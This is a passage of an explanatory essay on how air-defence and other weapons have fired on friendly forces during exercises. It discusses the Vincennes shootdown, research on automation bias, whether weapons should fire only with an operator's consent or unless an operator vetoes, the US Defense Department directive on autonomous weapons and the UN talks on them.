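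Weapons orders determine when crews may fire at something they cannot identify. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at something they have identified as hostile. This protects an aircraft with a broken transponder, since its failure to respond is not enough to justify firing. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.

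The table applies these measures to accidents from the earlier sections. The third column is a judgement about what would probably have happened.

| Measure | Accident | Would it have broken the chain? | Cost in readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training missiles without motors** | F-14 and Phantom, 1987 | Yes | The fighter can't defend the carrier until it rearms |
| **Missile without a warhead** | Jagvivek, 1988 | No, the missile had none and still killed a man | None for ships not firing |
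| **Safety plugs held by drill staff** | Saratoga, 1992 | Almost certainly | A delay in a real attack, perhaps fatal |
| **"Exercise" before every order** | Saratoga, 1992 | Probably | About a second per order |
| **Read-back of the same words** | Saratoga, 1992 | No | A few seconds |
| **Gun blocked until the towing jet is clear** | Yūgiri, 1996 | Yes, if someone other than the gunnery officer controlled the block | A shorter time to fire on each pass |
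| **Self-destruct timer** | Flight 1812, 2001 | Probably, if the timer was short enough and worked | Shorter range |
| **Two-person approval** | F/A-18 over Iraq, 2003 | Doubtful, since two batteries had already reported a missile | Several seconds |
| **"Weapons hold"** | Tornado, 2003 | No, the crew believed they were defending themselves | Slower attacks on threats to others |
| **End-stops** | Lohatla, 2007 | Probably, if they held a gun with a broken gearbox connection | Almost none against fixed targets |
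| **Checklist with a minimum distance** | Konarak, 2020 | Only if the ship's position was the cause | A later start |

The physical measures have the better record in the table, partly because removing a weapon's motor works even when people misunderstand the situation. They are also the hardest to keep in place when a real attack is possible. The navy's restriction on Sea Sparrow after the Saratoga accident allowed exceptions for this reason.

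### The human in the loop on the USS Vincennes

Human approval of every shot, which many people who worry about automated weapons want, does not always prevent mistakes. In the best-known example, the captain of the American cruiser USS Vincennes personally authorised the launch that brought down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard.

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988), found that an operator reported a military IFF code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The ship's recordings showed that the airliner had sent only its correct civilian code. The operator had probably left his equipment set to receive signals from around the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft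 on the ground.

Some of the crew then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the recordings showed it climbing steadily. The crew broadcast warnings and got no answer. About seven minutes after the airliner took off, the captain turned the firing key and the crew launched two missiles.

Fogarty concluded that the Aegis combat system had worked as designed and had the correct altitude, but that the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what they expected. The report called this "scenario fulfillment". The crew had some reason to expect an attack, because intelligence reports had warned of Iranian attacks and of F-14s at Bandar Abbas. After the reported military code, they seem to have taken all later information as further evidence of an attack.

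The machine's display made the error easier to make. The large screens showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude, so operators had to compare successive numbers on a small readout to tell whether it was climbing. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff later recommended putting altitude on the large screens. Fogarty's findings don't show whether a fully automatic system using the recorded data would have classified the airliner correctly or fired at it as an approaching aircraft that ignored warnings.

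The commander of the nearby frigate USS Sides had much of the same evidence but judged that the aircraft was not a threat. A rule requiring both ships to agree could have saved the airliner, whereas a second officer aboard the Vincennes might have shared the expectation that shaped the first report. In the foreword to Maclean's book, which uses the Vincennes as a case study, the Australian officer Charles Vandepeer writes that many of the failures in the book came from misreading things under the decision-makers' own control, and that the time to prevent such errors is long before the final seconds.

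### What the Navy learned about decisions under stress

In 1990, the navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Researchers put naval officers in simulators with ambiguous aircraft, too much information and too little time, and tested new displays and training. Cannon-Bowers and Salas (1998) collected the results in *Making Decisions Under Stress*.

One display showed commanders the evidence for and against each explanation of a track, so they did not have to remember it. Kelly, Morrison and Hutchins (1996) found that commanders who used it needed fewer messages to clarify the situation and identified more of the important contacts early. They also took more defensive action against imminent threats, so the display did not simply make them more hesitant.

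In *Adaptive Team Coordination*, Entin and Serfaty (1999) trained naval teams to offer information before anyone asked for it, and had leaders give short, regular summaries of the situation. These teams performed better than untrained ones. A summary such as "we are simulating an attack on three ships" would have exposed the misunderstanding on the Saratoga within seconds.

Simulator results don't show how many accidents such training prevents at sea. The training works only if crews practise together, and the Gettysburg's strike group had done too little of that before the 2024 shootdown.

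### Experiments on automation bias

On the Vincennes, people overrode good data. Automation bias is the opposite problem, trusting a machine too readily. Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, in which people miss an event because the machine didn't report it, from errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested how students in a simple flight simulator responded when a computer aid made mistakes. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had the aid, which was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those with only the instruments. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time,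 even though the instruments contradicted it.

*Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), a follow-up by the same researchers and Rosenblatt, found that two-person crews made errors of omission and commission as often as people working alone. This suggests that two-person approval may not help, at least when both people look at the same aid. The result might be different if one of them had a separate source, such as the exercise schedule. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission.

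*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) examines a rifle-mounted aid for telling friends from enemies. Like IFF, the aid returned "friend" or "unknown". In a simulator, 24 participants decided whether to shoot at figures, without the aid and with two versions of it. "Friend" was always correct, but "unknown" meant an enemy in only 67 percent of cases with one version and 80 percent with the other. The researchers told half of the participants these percentages, and that half came closer to relying on "unknown" as much as its accuracy warranted.

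This suggests that showing crews how often a warning is right would be an easy improvement, but the figure has to match the situation. A figure from Patriot's missile-heavy training would have misled its crews in 2003. The researchers in the experiment knew the proportions, which were fixed, but in a real exercise someone has to estimate them again whenever the mix of real and simulated threats changes.

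In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answers. The researchers attributed the advice to a human analyst or an AI system, and described it as more or less thoroughly tested. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most.

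A short course that familiarizes operators with an AI system could therefore do harm if it ends before they learn how the system fails. But the survey participants were members of the public, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Trained crews know more about their weapons and have habits and orders that a survey can't reproduce.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024), participants in a simulated drone mission briefly saw ambiguous images and decided whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice contained no information. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent on their first answers to about 50 percent on their final ones, which is no better than chance. The images were hard to judge,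 which gave participants a reason to take advice.

These experiments show that human approval can add very little. None tested a case in which the operator knows about a drill but the machine has no information about it. That knowledge might make operators much more willing to refuse, since they would have a definite reason to think the machine is wrong.

### Consent or veto with seconds to decide

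A weapon that fires only with the operator's consent and one that fires unless vetoed behave differently only when the operator runs out of time. Suppose a machine recommends firing and gives the operator ten seconds to decide. The operator decides correctly in 60 percent of cases, wrongly in 10 percent, and runs out of time in 30 percent. The table uses the earlier losses of 10 for a shot at a friend and 30 for a missed attack.

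| Situation | Rule | Shots at friends | Missed attacks | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exercise: 100 false alarms, 10 real attacks** | Consent | 10 | 4 | 220 |
| | Veto | 40 | 1 | 430 |
| **War: 10 false alarms, 100 real attacks** | Consent | 1 | 40 | 1,210 |
| | Veto | 4 | 10 | 340 |

Requiring the operator's consent before the weapon fires works better in an exercise, while letting it fire unless the operator vetoes it works better in a war, even if the machine and the operator are equally good in both. A navy could therefore require consent during exercises and allow the veto rule when it expects a heavy attack. This becomes dangerous if the setting is wrong for the situation. In 2003, a Patriot launcher on standby was safe until an order to make it ready allowed the automatic mode to fire.

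Automation bias weakens the case for requiring an operator's consent. An operator who approves every recommendation will hit all 100 friends in the exercise, and so do worse than an attentive operator who has only a veto. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared consent, veto and manual control in a simulation of remotely piloted aircraft, and found some advantages for consent. Consent may help partly because it keeps people involved, as JAPCC also argues. Oliverio (2026) reports in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* that a turret for stopping drones needed a person's authorisation at a Fort Bragg trial in August 2026.

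If a hundred drones arrive together, an operator who spends three seconds on each needs five minutes to approve all the shots. The operator could approve the whole group at once, but then a friendly aircraft among them would get no separate check.

### Human judgement and human error

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, argues for keeping the decision with people. A child beside a city street could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. A soldier considers intent and social cues to judge which, and Ramos thinks software, which compares images with patterns it has learned, can't do the same.

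In a drill, two actors with rifles may look exactly like attackers, but a guard who notices that bystanders are relaxed, or recognises one of the actors from the canteen, will hesitate. Software could use the same cues only if its designers had thought of them or its training data contained them.

Ramos' own experience supports the opposing case nearly as well. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it, so Ramos authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. He had several reports and a team he trusted, and still made the same kind of mistake as the crew of the Vincennes. Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions between the reports, and objects only to letting it make the decision.

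Ramos also allows that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as high altitude and the open ocean. The accidents in exercises suggest more caution, since the Saratoga, the Yūgiri and the Jagvivek were on the open sea and the Tornado was in the sky. An empty background makes an aircraft easier to detect, but it doesn't show that the aircraft is only pretending to attack.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might eventually behave better than soldiers, because they needn't fire first to protect themselves and feel no panic or anger. Calmness would have helped on the Vincennes, but not with a computer that had no information that a drill was under way, and the computer's speed would have made it act on the mistake sooner.

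Neither side can cite a fair comparison of error rates, with people and machines judging the same tracks under the same time pressure. Until one exists, the better argument for having a person decide during exercises is the practical one that people already know about the drill from briefings, conversations and the schedule on the wall, while a machine has only the information somebody has entered. That advantage disappears if nobody briefs the operator or if the attack leaves no time to think.

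### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. The Arms Control Association criticises the 2023 version for again leaving "appropriate" undefined. The vague wording lets the same policy cover a slow drone and a ship's last-second defence, but it also makes a breach hard to prove.

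The directive is more specific about testing, and requires realistic trials against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. Changes made after the first operational tests must also be tested to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features. If a change creates a new operating state, testers may have to examine that state separately, and new ways of switching between states may require another test of the whole system. These requirements ought to cover a new training mode, including the moment when it ends and live firing becomes possible.

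Operators must be able to understand what they need to do and what the system will do. The interface must show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, this standard would have required the Patriot's display to warn crews that, in automatic mode, "ready" meant "fire".

The weapon must also complete its engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask for further instructions. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive mentioned only time. But Paul Scharre of CNAS (2023) pointed out that testing no longer has to "ensure" this behaviour, only to "provide sufficient confidence" in it. The new requirement is weaker but more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a complex weapon will behave.

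To prevent unintended engagements, the directive requires officials to set testing standards and watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for more tests. An exercise is such a change, because friendly forces act like enemies, though the directive doesn't identify it as one. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The directive's definition of fielding excludes use in exercises, so a weapon could take part in one before its second approval. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

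Most of the defence systems in the accidents described here would not need those reviews, because people supervise the systems or select their targets. The testing and interface rules still apply to them. The 2023 text appears to remain in force, although the deadline for updating it passed in early September 2026.

### The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of an international instrument, but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

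The talks have mainly concerned weapons in armed conflict, so any eventual rules may not mention exercises. A rule limiting where and for how long a weapon can attack would still protect people in an exercise, but a rule requiring human control would do so only if the person in control knew about the exercise.
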